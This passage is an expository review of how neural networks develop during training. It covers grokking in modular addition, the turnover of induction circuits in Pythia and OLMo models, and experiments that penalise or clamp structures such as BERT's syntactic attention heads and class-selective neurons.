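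There are two good ways to do this task. A memorising solution compares the examples with the rules on the list and gives most weight to those that fit. A general solution, ridge regression, works out a rule from the examples, with a slight bias toward small coefficients. Suppose the list contains only y = x and y = 3x, and the input gives one example, x = 1 and y = 5. With the noise level used in the experiment, the memorising solution would give almost all the weight to y = 3x, while ridge regression would estimate y = 4.44x. At x = 2, the memorising solution would predict 6 and ridge regression about 8.9.

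Finished networks behaved like the memorising solution when trained on 128 or fewer rules, and like ridge regression when trained on 362 or more. Those trained on 182 or 256 rules ended between the two. With 16 to 128 rules, the network first approached ridge regression and became better at rules outside its training set, then lost much of that ability as it specialised. Comparing the predictions of all the checkpoints on the same 512 sequences revealed this reversal.

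They explain the detour with the free energy formula. For intermediate numbers of rules (M), the formula favours ridge regression early in training because that solution is simpler, and memorising later because it is more accurate. Estimated learning coefficients partly supported this. In networks that memorised, the coefficient rose with M and passed that of the ridge solution at about the value of M where the detour began, but it unexpectedly stopped rising above 32 rules. The formula also implies that memorising should always replace ridge regression eventually, but with 362 or more rules it had not done so by the end of training.

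The two solutions give different outputs, so testing a finished network on a new rule is enough to tell which one it resembles. Unlike this test, the checkpoints show that a network that memorises used to generalise. If remnants of the general solution survived inside the network, this history would bear on its present mechanism. Carroll and colleagues did not investigate that, because their evidence was mainly behavioural and they did not decode the circuits.

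### Modular addition, decoded from the end

Modular addition is the clearest counterexample to the claim that researchers need training history to read a network's mechanisms. Given two numbers a and b from 0 to p − 1, a network must return the remainder when a + b is divided by p. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a flexible network can memorise any training sample from the p² possible sums, although one short rule generates them all. In grokking, the network fits its training sums long before it learns to answer unseen ones.

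Nanda, Lieberum and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained one-layer transformers on this task, and Nanda worked out the main model's algorithm from its weights. The model places each number on a circle, like an hour on a clock face, at an angle of wa, where w = 2πk/p and k is a whole number called the frequency. It then adds the angles using identities such as

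cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb).

Finally, it scores every possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which is 1 for the correct answer. With p = 113 and k = 1, an answer that is off by one still scores 0.998, so this frequency barely separates it from the correct answer. With k = 40, the same wrong answer scores −0.61. The model combines several frequencies, and only the correct answer scores high on all of them.

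The researchers used the decoded algorithm to decide what to measure in the checkpoints. They computed restricted loss with only the frequencies that the finished algorithm uses, and excluded loss with those frequencies removed. These measures showed three phases: memorisation, formation of the general circuit, and cleanup, when the memorised solution faded. According to the summary in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), the components responsible for generalisation formed before the sharp improvement on unseen sums. That improvement came during cleanup, because the memorised solution had been adding noise. In this case, the researchers used the final weights to explain the training history. Someone who saw only the flat test loss could easily have concluded that nothing useful was happening.

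Researchers can also tell from a finished network which of two algorithms it uses to get the right sums. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) calls the algorithm above the Clock. The other, the Pizza, takes the midpoint of the two numbers' positions on the circle. On a 12-hour clock, 11 + 1 and 3 + 9 both come to 12. The midpoint of 11 and 1 is close to the 12, but 3 and 9 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre, which points in no direction. At a single frequency, a Pizza network's signal is therefore strong for some pairs and weak for others with the same sum, whereas a Clock network's signal depends only on the sum.

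The paper turns this difference into a measurement called distance irrelevance. A second measurement, gradient symmetricity, compares how sensitive an output is to each of the two inputs. The Pizza's sensitivities are symmetrical because it averages the inputs, while the Clock's are not. Neither measurement requires checkpoints from earlier in training. The researchers used both to study which architectures and training settings lead to which algorithm, and also found other algorithms. A later paper, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), argues for a single algorithm at a more abstract level. If so, whether the Clock and the Pizza count as different algorithms depends on how much detail an explanation should include, which cannot be determined from the training history.

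Decoding was easier here than it would be in most networks. The task has a simple mathematical structure, and once someone had noticed periodic patterns in the network, they could use trigonometry to form a hypothesis about what the patterns did. The result shows that training history is not always needed but, like parameter decomposition's success on toy models, it is weaker evidence about language models.

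More recent work again examines why generalisation is delayed. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) analyses two-layer networks from the start of training to the finished algorithm. It describes that algorithm as a majority vote, in which many noisy units together identify the right sum, and attributes the later stages of training to weight decay, a penalty on large weights that removes unneeded frequencies. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) instead treats grokking as selection between basins, the regions of weight space around different solutions.

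The memorising and general solutions both fit the training data almost perfectly, so nL is nearly the same for each, and the general one is simpler. The two main terms of the free energy formula therefore favour the general solution at every value of n. That would explain why training eventually settles on it, but not why the network memorises first. Carroll and colleagues also note this gap, and suggest that the smaller terms the formula leaves out might account for it.

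### Hidden changes and artificial stages

Evidence from training history depends on knowing when a network changed, and the loss curve can hide this. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) argues that a smooth average can conceal many separate breakthroughs. Suppose the training data contain 100 kinds of example, and the loss on each kind drops suddenly from 2 to 0 at a different moment. The average falls in 100 steps of 0.02, which looks like gradual improvement. Someone studying only the average would have no reason to look for separate mechanisms.

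Breaking an average down by type of example or by component can reveal changes that the average hides. The two induction heads that Wang and colleagues studied formed several thousand training steps apart, but the team saw only one peak when they measured both heads' weights together.

The opposite danger is that a stage may exist only because of how someone measured it. Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that their stage boundaries depend on the checkpoint spacing, the amount of smoothing, the time scale and how flat a curve must be to count as level. The time scale matters because they calculated slopes against the logarithm of the step number. On that scale, a coefficient that rises by 1 every 1,000 steps has a slope of 1 at step 1,000 and 100 at step 100,000, so the same rate of change could count as a plateau early in training but not later.

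The researchers repeated the language model's training with five random seeds. The first four stages appeared every time, but in three runs the last one split into further stages. In the regression model, measures of the loss surface's curvature did not show three of the four boundaries that the learning coefficient had revealed. The coefficient may be more sensitive, or some boundaries may be less significant than they look. Independent measures of behaviour and attention changed at about the same times, which supports the boundaries. The coefficient's values are less certain, because the theory defines it only at a minimum of the loss, and a network is rarely at one during training.

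Whether a run counts as grokking depends on the definition. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) requires test accuracy to first exceed 95 per cent at least 500 epochs (passes through the training data) after training accuracy reaches 100 per cent. *From Approximation to Emergence* measures the delay as the ratio of the later time to the earlier one. A run that reaches the two thresholds at epochs 20 and 420 has a ratio of 21, but its delay is shorter than 500 epochs. A run that reaches them at epochs 10,000 and 10,600 has a long enough delay, but a ratio of only 1.06.

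Timing is also less informative when a stage is long. The language model's second stage lasted 5,600 steps and included three developments (common sequences, the use of position and the foundations of the induction circuit), so a head that changed during it could have been involved in any of them.

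## Language models examined at successive checkpoints

Few researchers can afford to retrain a large language model, so those who study how one develops rely on the checkpoints its makers saved. Much of their work concerns induction heads, which also formed in the two-layer language model that Hoogland and colleagues followed. An influential early paper used when these heads appear as evidence of what they do. Later studies have shown that a head's role can change substantially after it appears.

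### Induction heads and in-context learning

In-context learning is a language model's ability to use earlier parts of a text to predict later parts, without any change to its weights. Induction heads contribute by continuing repeated sequences. For example, a story might mention "Vera Lindqvist" and later repeat "Vera". At the position of "Lindqvist", a head in an earlier layer has recorded that the previous word was "Vera". At the second "Vera", the induction head attends to the position with that record and makes "Lindqvist" more probable as the next word. This works even if the name never occurred in the training data.

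*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) found that language models with more than one layer go through an abrupt change early in training, when induction heads form, in-context learning improves sharply, and the loss curve has a bump. The paper suggested that induction heads cause the improvement, and that similar heads might account for most in-context learning in large models.

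Some other factor could have produced the heads and the improvement at the same time. Olsson and colleagues checked that the change did not coincide with a scheduled adjustment to the learning rate or weight decay, and they saw it develop in the same way when they trained some small models on different data. They also compared a model's predictions before and after the change on the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter book. After the change, the model was worse at predicting a word when the preceding word had earlier been followed by a different one. An induction head should cause this error, because a model that has learned to expect "Lindqvist" after "Vera" will do badly on "Vera laughed". There is no particular reason to expect the error from a general improvement in the use of context, so the observation favours induction heads over that explanation, although Olsson and colleagues describe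 this check as anecdotal.

Researchers can study much simpler networks more closely. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a minimal transformer in which 19 numbers summarise the weights that matter. Three of them form an induction head, and the loss falls as those three grow. When the researchers trained only these three, the head formed in almost the same way and slightly sooner.

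Both results concern the period when the heads formed, but a model may train for a long time afterwards. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), a small transformer learned to choose between two labels, and second-layer induction heads formed as its loss fell sharply. The researchers cut the direct connection between the first-layer heads and the output. This lowered the finished network's accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, to 99.98 per cent, although the connection had helped at earlier checkpoints. The connection had become vestigial, but the first-layer heads may still have been necessary, because the cut did not affect what they sent to the second layer.

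### Stable algorithms and changing heads

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, tracked the circuits for four tasks as Pythia models trained. They divided each model into attention heads and MLP blocks, which are layers of ordinary hidden units. According to a summary by Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, the circuits kept the same algorithm during training, though their size and components could change. A description of the algorithm would therefore apply to many checkpoints, though a list of the heads that carry it out might apply to only a few.

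Individual attention heads can also change function during training. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose outputs represent the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate, such as giving the opposite of a word. Many of the strongest function-vector heads started as induction heads. They formed at about the same time as the specialised induction heads and at first scored about as high on induction, but their induction scores later fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no heads that changed in the other direction.

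A researcher who knew only that such a head had formed along with in-context learning would probably call it an induction head. Tests on the finished model would correctly identify what the head now specializes in, but not that its specialism had changed. But a lower induction score does not prove that a head has stopped contributing to induction, and checking this requires ablation.

### Turnover in the induction circuit

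Circuit turnover occurs when other components replace some of those in a circuit while the behaviour persists. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026), a preprint, measured it in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. OLMoE 1B-7B has 7 billion weights but uses about 1 billion for any one token.

Xu made 2,000 sequences of random tokens, each containing a token A followed by a token B and ending in a second A. An induction head should attend from that final A to B. Xu divided each head's attention to B by a baseline for other positions and counted the head as part of the circuit if the ratio was at least 50. Xu repeated the test on every head at roughly ten checkpoints per model.

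Two thirds of the final circuit's heads had appeared within the first 0.3 to 2 per cent of training, yet the first circuit had little in common with the final one. Xu measured their overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of heads in both circuits divided by the number in at least one, and found 0.33 for Pythia and OLMo and 0.29 for OLMoE.

Suppose the first circuit contains heads A, B, C, D and E, and the final one contains A, B and F. Two of the three final heads were present from the start, but this measure ignores C, D and E because they are missing from the final circuit. The Jaccard index counts all six heads, of which the circuits share two, so it is 2/6, or 0.33. Xu's figures imply exactly these numbers for Pythia.

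A low index does not always mean that heads dropped out. If a circuit starts with only A and later adds B and C, the index is again 0.33. OLMo's circuit developed like this, with heads joining and none leaving, so only Pythia and OLMoE show turnover in the full sense. There, the changes were large:

| Model and head | Induction score in the first circuit | Final induction score |
|---|---|---|
| OLMoE, L7H15 | 165 | 3 |
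| OLMoE, L6H1 | 156 | 1 |
| OLMoE, L9H8 | 25 | 165 |
| Pythia, L5H7 | 164 | About 50 |
| Pythia, L7H0 | Below 50 | 113 |

L7H15 is head 15 in layer 7, counting from zero. The overlap between the first and final circuits stayed between 0.2 and 0.5 when Xu varied the cutoff from 30 to 100, so the result does not depend on a few heads near the cutoff.

Many heads in trained language models are attention sinks, which attend to the first token regardless of the text. The number of sinks rose during training from 7 to 63 in Pythia, from 11 to 202 in OLMo and from 4 to 176 in OLMoE, and no head that became a sink ever stopped being one. Knowing that a head became a sink early in training would therefore be a much better guide to its present role than knowing that it became an induction head early.

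The checkpoints are too sparse to show how any of this happened. Xu dates Pythia's first circuit to about 6 billion tokens of training, but the previous checkpoint in the main series is at 1.1 billion. In a separate check, Xu found a head with an induction score of 125 at step 1,000, or about 2 billion tokens, so some turnover may have happened before the "first" circuit. OLMoE's circuit already existed at the earliest public checkpoint, at 20 billion tokens. Xu also describes a sharp transition in OLMo, where the share of heads acting as sinks rose from 7 to 70 per cent, but the two checkpoints are 147 billion tokens apart, so the rise may have been gradual. Each model came from a single training run, and Xu does not expect the same heads to fade or join in another run.

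### What the fading heads still do

Xu tested whether the fading heads had left the circuit by zeroing them and measuring how often the model still predicted B. For comparison, Xu also zeroed random heads in the same layers.

| Heads set to zero | What they became | Change in accuracy when the circuit formed | Change in the final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia's three fading heads | Attention sinks | −10.2 points | +0.3 points |
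| OLMoE, L10H2 | Attention sink | Not reported | −0.3 points |
| OLMoE, L6H1 | Duplicate-token head | Not reported | −3.1 points |
| OLMoE, L3H15 | Duplicate-token head from the start | Not reported | −3.2 points |

Heads that turned into sinks no longer mattered for induction. L6H1 still did, although it had almost completely stopped attending to B. It had become a duplicate-token head, which attends from a token to an earlier copy of it, in this case from the second A to the first. Xu argues that finding the earlier copy is one step of induction, so L6H1 had changed roles within the same circuit. L3H15 supports this reading, since it always attended to duplicates and never had an induction score above 1, but was still important.

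The ablations show that L6H1 affects the prediction of B. They are weaker evidence that it helps by finding the first A, because a head could attend there and affect the prediction in some other way. Only OLMoE had heads that changed from induction to duplicate detection, so it is unclear how common that change is.

The effects of zeroing heads are also hard to measure because the final models predicted B correctly on only 4 to 5 per cent of the sequences. Zeroing L6H1 lowered accuracy by three points, which was most of what remained, but zeroing a single set of random heads can also move the result by several points. Xu therefore used between four and eight random sets for each comparison. Zeroing Pythia's fading heads had lowered accuracy by about 10 points when the circuit formed, so Pythia's accuracy must have been higher then than at the end. The behaviour therefore became weaker while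 its circuit changed, at least on these artificial sequences.

### A new route for subject–verb agreement

The behaviour was steadier in the preprint by Yao and colleagues, who studied how models choose "is" or "are" after phrases such as "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet". A model has to detect whether the subject is singular or plural, carry that information past "cabinet", and use it to choose the verb. Pythia-1B chose correctly for both sentences in 99 per cent of pairs by step 2,000, and in 95 per cent at the end of training, step 143,000.

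They tested each head in two ways. First they replaced the head's activation with its average and measured the share of the model's preference for the correct verb that disappeared, which they call the head's necessity. Then they replaced the activation with the one from the other sentence in the pair and measured how far the preference moved towards the wrong verb, which they call sufficiency.

At first, heads L15H7 and L15H2 carried almost all the information about grammatical number to the position where the model predicts the verb. By step 18,000, L13H7 had become the most important head, and it remained so until the end of training, with L15H2 as a weaker second route. The team found similar changes in ten training runs of the smaller Pythia-410M. No model had the same three leading heads at step 2,000 as at the end.

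The neurons that detected the subject's number were much more stable. At step 18,000, a group of 21 neurons accounted for at least half the effect in Pythia-1B. All 21 had belonged to a larger group at step 8,000, and 18 belonged to the group at the final checkpoint. As L13H7 took over, the neurons that had worked with L15H7 began to work with it instead.

Yao and colleagues also built a small circuit for the final model from L13H7 and 18 neurons, ten active at the subject and eight where the model predicts the verb. Before any intervention, the correct verb's log probability exceeded the wrong verb's by 3.48 on average. Replacing the circuit's activations with their averages cut this gap to 0.76, so its necessity was

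(3.48 − 0.76) / 3.48 = 78 per cent.

Swapping in activations from the other sentence changed the gap to −2.29. Since changing the sentence itself would have changed the gap to −3.48, the circuit's sufficiency was

(3.48 + 2.29) / (3.48 + 3.48) = 83 per cent.

The circuit did almost as well on sentences from Wikipedia, with 73 per cent necessity and 82 per cent sufficiency. The researchers chose some of its neurons by hand and do not claim that it is the complete mechanism. They built and tested it on the final checkpoint, which was enough to show the model's current route and its effect, but they needed the earlier checkpoints to discover that the model had previously used a different route. They suggest that the early, diffuse circuit served as a scaffold for the later, smaller one. Ablating the finished model could not confirm this, because it is a claim about what training required.

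### Early formation as evidence of a present role

Turnover weakens the fourth premise of the argument from training history, that a decomposition is more likely to describe how the network works now if it fits what happened in training. For example, L15H7 became important just as Pythia-1B learned agreement, but a researcher who concluded from this that it was still the main route would be wrong.

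Early formation is still evidence that a head belongs to the final induction circuit. Pythia 1B has 128 heads, three of them in the final circuit, so a head chosen at random has a 2.3 per cent chance of being in it. Xu's figures imply that the first circuit had five heads and that two of them remained, so the chance for a head from the first circuit is 40 per cent. The likelihood ratio is about 28, because two of the final circuit's three heads had been in the first circuit, compared with only 3 of the other 125. Even so, three of the first circuit's five heads had left. These numbers come from one model, but they show how strong evidence from training can still lead to the wrong conclusion about a particular head. In any case, testing all 128 heads in the final model takes one more run of the same screen.

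Xu found an even earlier sign of specialisation. The outputs of Pythia's leading induction head became far more varied between 0.13 and 0.54 billion tokens of training, well before the head attended to B. But the outputs of heads that later faded also became more varied, so this sign couldn't be used to tell which heads would stay either.

The agreement results suggest that the inference is safer for some parts than others. Of the 21 neurons that were important at step 18,000, 18 were still important at the end of training.

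Turnover also gives researchers a reason to look for vestigial structures, as Saphra recommends, because it shows that parts of real language models lose their former roles. Researchers can use a record of which heads have faded to choose a group to ablate, but they need the ablation to determine whether that group is vestigial. In OLMoE, attention scores alone would have suggested that L6H1 was vestigial when it was still contributing. Even Pythia's three fading heads may be useful as attention sinks, since Xu tested only their contribution to induction.

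### Features followed with crosscoders

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, used a crosscoder, which learns one dictionary for many checkpoints. With a separate sparse autoencoder at every checkpoint, they would have had to work out which entries in the different dictionaries correspond. For each input, the crosscoder's encoder takes the activations from all the checkpoints and produces a single strength for each dictionary entry. Each entry has a separate direction at every checkpoint, which the decoder uses to reconstruct that checkpoint's activations.

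The crosscoder's training penalises long directions, so an entry's direction shrinks almost to zero at checkpoints where the feature is absent. If an entry for plural nouns has directions of length 0, 0, 0.8 and 1 at four checkpoints, the feature appeared between the second and the third. The direction may turn as the language model trains, but the crosscoder still represents it as one feature because the entry's strengths are shared across checkpoints.

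The team applied this to one middle layer in each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, using 32 of the 154 public checkpoints. Some features were present in the randomly initialized network and gradually faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000, when existing features also shifted to directions almost at right angles to their earlier ones. After that the directions changed more slowly, and most features that had formed lasted for more than 60 per cent of the checkpoints.

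In Pythia-6.9B, induction features mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Xu found induction heads in Pythia 1B by step 3,000. The models differ in size, so the results do not contradict each other, but the step at which "induction" forms may depend on whether researchers look for heads or features.

The crosscoder also showed that the features behind subject–verb agreement changed during training. For sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", three features were each the largest contributor to Pythia-160M's choice of verb at different checkpoints. One marked compound subjects and phrases like "near the desk", and the other two marked where such phrases end. Removing a few dozen of the most important features disrupted agreement, and keeping only those features restored it.

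An ordinary autoencoder trained on the final checkpoint could find the features present at the end, but that checkpoint could not show which features had faded or when the rest had formed. Ge and colleagues report that crosscoders performed about as well as autoencoders trained on single checkpoints.

Training history can also affect which dictionary a crosscoder learns for the final model. The crosscoder uses a single list of feature strengths for all checkpoints, which favours features that respond to the same inputs for much of training. This is the closest these methods come to using history to choose between decompositions, but the preference comes from the crosscoder's design and is not evidence that the finished network uses those features.

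### Susceptibilities and the spacing fin

In a 2025 preprint, Wang, Baker and colleagues, in *Embryology of a Language Model*, looked for new structures in the same two-layer language model that Hoogland and colleagues had divided into stages. They used susceptibilities, which measure how each attention head affects the prediction of a particular token in a particular context. The measurement starts with many small random changes to the head's weights. Then

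susceptibility = −covariance(change in overall loss, loss on this token − overall loss).

If changes that harm the model in general harm this prediction even more, the susceptibility is negative, which suggests that the head supports the prediction. A positive value suggests that the head works against it. The model has 16 heads, so each token in its context gets 16 susceptibilities.

The researchers plotted these lists of 16 numbers as points on a plane using UMAP, a method that tries to keep similar points close together. Their main plots show four checkpoints. The known induction circuit thickened the cloud of points as it formed, because tokens that repeated an earlier pattern separated from the rest. The plots also showed a "spacing fin" that nobody had been looking for. By step 9,000, some spaces and other spacing tokens had formed a separate cluster, which later rejoined the main cloud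 and stuck out from it like a fin. Tokens farther out along the fin tended to follow longer runs of spaces, in some cases hundreds.

Wang and colleagues infer that the model distinguishes spaces by counting how many came before. They can't fully explain how it does this, and the computation may be spread across many attention heads. UMAP can distort distances, but they checked the pattern directly by grouping spacing tokens by the number of preceding spaces and averaging the susceptibilities in each group.

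They made that check at the end of training, when the fin was plainly visible. The final checkpoint would have been enough to find it, because computing susceptibilities requires only the weights at one moment and some data. The earlier checkpoints helped them notice the fin, which was the most obvious development in the plots after the changes linked to induction, but did not explain the counting.

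### Loss geometry and a bracket circuit

In a preprint, Ji and colleagues tested whether the geometry of the loss changes whenever a component's role changes. If it did, the geometry would be more useful for finding mechanisms. They used all 154 public checkpoints of Pythia-1B and a task whose correct algorithm is known. Given nested brackets such as ( [ ], the model must predict the closing bracket that matches the most recent unmatched opening one. With four kinds of bracket, the final model was right about 60 per cent of the time.

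They first identified a circuit without using geometry, assigning roles to 26 of the model's 144 heads and MLP blocks through ablations and other tests. Some encode the brackets, others track which are open, and later ones select the closing bracket. Removing the directions that track open brackets cut accuracy on held-out sequences from 61 to 15 per cent, while removing the same number of random directions left it at about 60 per cent.

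For every component, the team then measured the Fisher trace, which reflects how much the model's predictions change on average after small random changes to that component's weights. They compared it with the effect of setting the component's output to zero. Between neighbouring checkpoints, changes in the two measures had a median partial rank correlation of 0.51, after allowing for changes in the model's loss, the size of its weights and the training step. (A rank correlation is 1 if two quantities put the data in the same order, and about 0 if they are unrelated.) The correlation was 0.56 for the circuit's 26 components and 0.49 for the rest.

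Most of the agreement between components' Fisher traces and their ablation effects came from a trend across the whole model. When Ji and colleagues compared each component's Fisher trace with the median ablation effect across all components, the correlation was still 0.50. Although 82 per cent of components matched their own ablation effects better than they matched others', changes in the Fisher trace would be a poor way to identify which component had just taken on a role.

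Another, much more specific measure is how much the predictions change when a component's output is scaled slightly up or down. Changes in this measure had a correlation of 0.97 with changes in the ablation effect. This agreement is less surprising because scaling an output slightly is close to a partial ablation. The measure also requires only one checkpoint at a time.

Some information about the task was present before training. A simple linear calculation on the starting network's activations could recover how deeply the brackets were nested with an R² of 0.86, where 1 would be perfect. For the distance to the most recent unmatched opening bracket, R² rose from 0.03 at the start to 0.68 by the end of training. The starting checkpoint therefore shows that only the distance needed training to become recoverable, but it does not show whether the finished model uses either quantity.

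Because the eight heads in the first layer were redundant, removing them together did far more damage than the sum of their separate effects. Changes in their combined Fisher traces tracked changes in that sum (correlation 0.71) but had almost no relation to changes in the effect of removing all eight (correlation 0.03). Following each head separately through training would therefore have missed their effect as a group, which removing them together at any one checkpoint could reveal.

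At the final checkpoint, ranking the 144 components by estimated learning coefficient gave roughly the same order as ranking them by ablation effect, with a rank correlation of 0.64. For brackets in natural text, where the team had not identified a circuit, the correlation was only 0.16.

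## Experiments that change the course of training

Checkpoints show what happened when a model trained normally, but not what would have happened if one structure had failed to form. To find out, Saphra and several other researchers have intervened in training.

### Order and dependence

If structure A always appears before ability B, B may depend on A, or a third development, such as better representations of individual words, may produce both but affect A sooner. A and B may also be unrelated, with A learned faster. For example, if the error in A halves every 100 steps and the error in B halves every 400, A will be 90 per cent complete after about 330 steps and B after about 1,330. Every run would show the same order, so repeating the run would not reveal whether B depends on A.

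To test whether mechanism B needs mechanism A to form, an experimenter can prevent or delay A during training and see what happens to B. Ablation can't test this, because it removes A only after both have formed.

| Relation between A and B | A prevented during training | A removed from the finished network |
|---|---|---|
| B needs A to form, but then works without it | B does not form | B survives |
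| The finished network uses A for B, but could have learned B another way | B forms another way | B fails |
| B needs A both to form and to work | B does not form | B fails |
| A and B share a cause, or A is only learned faster | B forms as usual | B survives |

Both experiments are necessary to tell the four cases apart. Real results are usually matters of degree. The table also assumes that the experimenter can change A alone. If preventing A also disturbs a cause that A and B share, B may fail to form even though it doesn't depend on A.

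### Syntactic attention in BERT

*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) studied BERT, an early transformer that learns to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. Some of its attention heads specialise in grammatical relations, for example by attending from a noun to the adjective that describes it. In normal training, this syntactic attention appeared abruptly during a steep fall in the loss, and scores on BLiMP, a grammar test, rose sharply soon afterwards. BLiMP consists of pairs of sentences, such as "These patients do respect themselves" and the same sentence ending in "himself". The model is correct if it assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence.

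Syntactic attention emerged before grammatical ability during training, which suggested that grammar depended on it. But across 25 fully trained BERT models with different random seeds, those with more syntactic attention were no better at grammar.

The team then added a term to the loss that penalised or rewarded attention between grammatically connected words. They trained three models with each setting and compared them with three trained normally. These are the averages after 100,000 steps:

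| Syntactic attention | Loss | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.77 | 0.74 |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that syntactic attention is necessary for grammatical ability to develop, but their results support the weaker claim that it helps. The normal models scored 0.74 and the penalised models 0.67, where guessing would score 0.50, so the penalised models kept about 70 per cent of the normal models' advantage over guessing. The researchers also say that the model eventually finds other ways to represent some of these abilities.

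The penalty also raised the loss, so grammar might have suffered only because the whole model was worse. But rewarding syntactic attention raised the loss even more without lowering the grammar score, which makes general damage a less likely explanation. The team concedes that the penalty may have acted on something closely associated with syntactic attention, but notes that when they changed when syntactic attention appeared, grammar still improved after it. If grammar had been developing independently of syntactic attention, delaying syntactic attention long enough should have reversed the order. However, the order could also stay the same if both depended on a shared cause that the penalty delayed.

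When the team penalised syntactic attention, the loss began its first sharp fall earlier, at around step 6,000, apparently because the model was learning to use more distant context instead. If they lifted the penalty before then, syntactic attention appeared sooner and more strongly than usual. If they lifted it much later, the usual spike in syntactic attention never came. The two strategies seem to compete, so one can prevent the other from forming. The order of events had hidden this relationship. A brief penalty gave a small benefit, but it was no longer significant after longer training.

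None of this establishes what the heads do in a finished BERT. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which removing such heads did more damage than removing others, but consider it weak evidence because a network may fail to recover from losing a part it does not truly rely on. Penalising the heads during training avoids that problem, but it can't show whether the finished model still uses them or needed them only while learning.

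### Holding parts of an induction circuit fixed

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* studies why induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, form so suddenly. It trains a small transformer on sequences containing two labelled images and a third image that matches one of them, and the model has to give the matching label. The method, clamping, holds chosen activations at their ideal values throughout training, so the model only has to learn the rest.

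A simple calculation shows how clamping can reveal interacting parts. Suppose training has to make the product abc equal 1, and a, b and c all start at 0.1. If the loss is ½(1 − abc)², gradient descent increases a at a rate proportional to

(1 − abc) × bc.

At the start, the gradient with respect to a is about 0.01. If b and c are fixed at 1 from the beginning, it is 0.9, about 90 times as large. When all three are learned together, each improves slowly until the others have improved, so the loss stays on a long plateau and then falls suddenly. When only a is learned, the loss falls smoothly.

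The researchers looked for the same pattern in a model with one active second-layer head:

| Held fixed during training | How the loss fell |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Plateau, then a change lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| A first-layer head's attention to the previous token | Much the same |
| The whole first-layer contribution | A sharper change, lasting about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying the label to the output | A short plateau, then a change lasting about 50,000 iterations |
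| The first layer and copying | Almost smoothly |
| Everything needed to find the right label | Smoothly |

They concluded that three parts interact: recording the previous token in the first layer, using that record in the second-layer head to find the right label, and copying the label. Earlier researchers had concentrated on finding the label and assumed that copying was easy. Adding more kinds of image slowed the part that finds the label, while adding more labels slowed the part that copies it, which explained why each change to the data delayed the induction head.

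However, when the team substituted a perfect attention pattern at each checkpoint from normal training and measured the loss, the copying part also seemed to form abruptly. Copying had improved slowly while the head was bad at finding the label, and correcting the attention afterwards could not undo that delay. The measurement therefore showed when copying improved, but not what had held it back.

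The order in which heads formed was also misleading about how fast each could learn alone. The model had eight second-layer heads, and each could learn the task when trained with the other seven switched off, though more slowly than all eight together. Head 3 learned fastest alone and also formed first in the full model. Head 1 formed second in the full model but was the third slowest alone. The researchers suggest that Head 3 helped it form.

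The team first tried to clamp the first layer by copying its weights from a finished model and freezing them. Learning was much faster if both models had started from the same random seed, because the second layer also had to learn where in the residual stream to find the first layer's output. They fixed activations instead to avoid this effect, but one of these clamps made the task slightly easier than normal because it separated signals that usually overlap.

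These experiments explain why the circuit forms abruptly, but they don't show which of the rival accounts of the finished circuit is correct. Ablating heads in the finished model was enough to show how the task was distributed across them. The model reached about 98 per cent accuracy with only head 3, and also with only the other seven heads. Removing any one of those seven had almost no effect, so an experimenter who removed heads only one at a time would have underestimated their contribution.

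### Class-selective neurons

Image classifiers often contain neurons that respond much more to one class of image than to others. Researchers measure this with a selectivity index. They take a neuron's average activation on the class that activates it most and its average activation on all other classes, then divide the difference between these averages by their sum. If a neuron averages 3 on cats and 1 on everything else, its index is (3 − 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.5.

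Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested whether networks need selective neurons by adding a penalty on selectivity to the loss throughout training. They trained 20 copies with each setting. In a network trained on CIFAR10, a data set of small images, they could reduce average selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without affecting accuracy. Reducing it by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by about 2 per cent. In another network, trained on a harder data set, reducing selectivity improved accuracy by more than 2 per cent. Increasing selectivity lowered accuracy in every model they tried. They also checked that the penalty had not just moved selectivity from single neurons to combinations of neurons.

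Leavitt and Morcos chose this method because they thought ablation could not show whether a network needs to learn selectivity, and could miss neurons that can compensate for one another.

Both researchers also co-authored *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, 2023), which examines why networks form these neurons if they don't need them. The team trained ResNet-50, a much larger classifier, on the ImageNet photograph collection for 90 epochs. Selectivity rose sharply during the first epoch. Over the next few epochs it fell in the early and middle layers but stayed high in the last ones.

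They then penalised selectivity in the early and middle layers, starting at different times, with five runs for each main comparison. Networks penalised from the start were significantly less accurate than normal ones, while those penalised from epoch 5 were almost as accurate. Starting at epoch 1 also did little harm, so the penalty mattered mainly during the first epoch. Ranadive and colleagues concluded that the selective neurons in finished networks are vestigial, left over from a brief period when they were essential.

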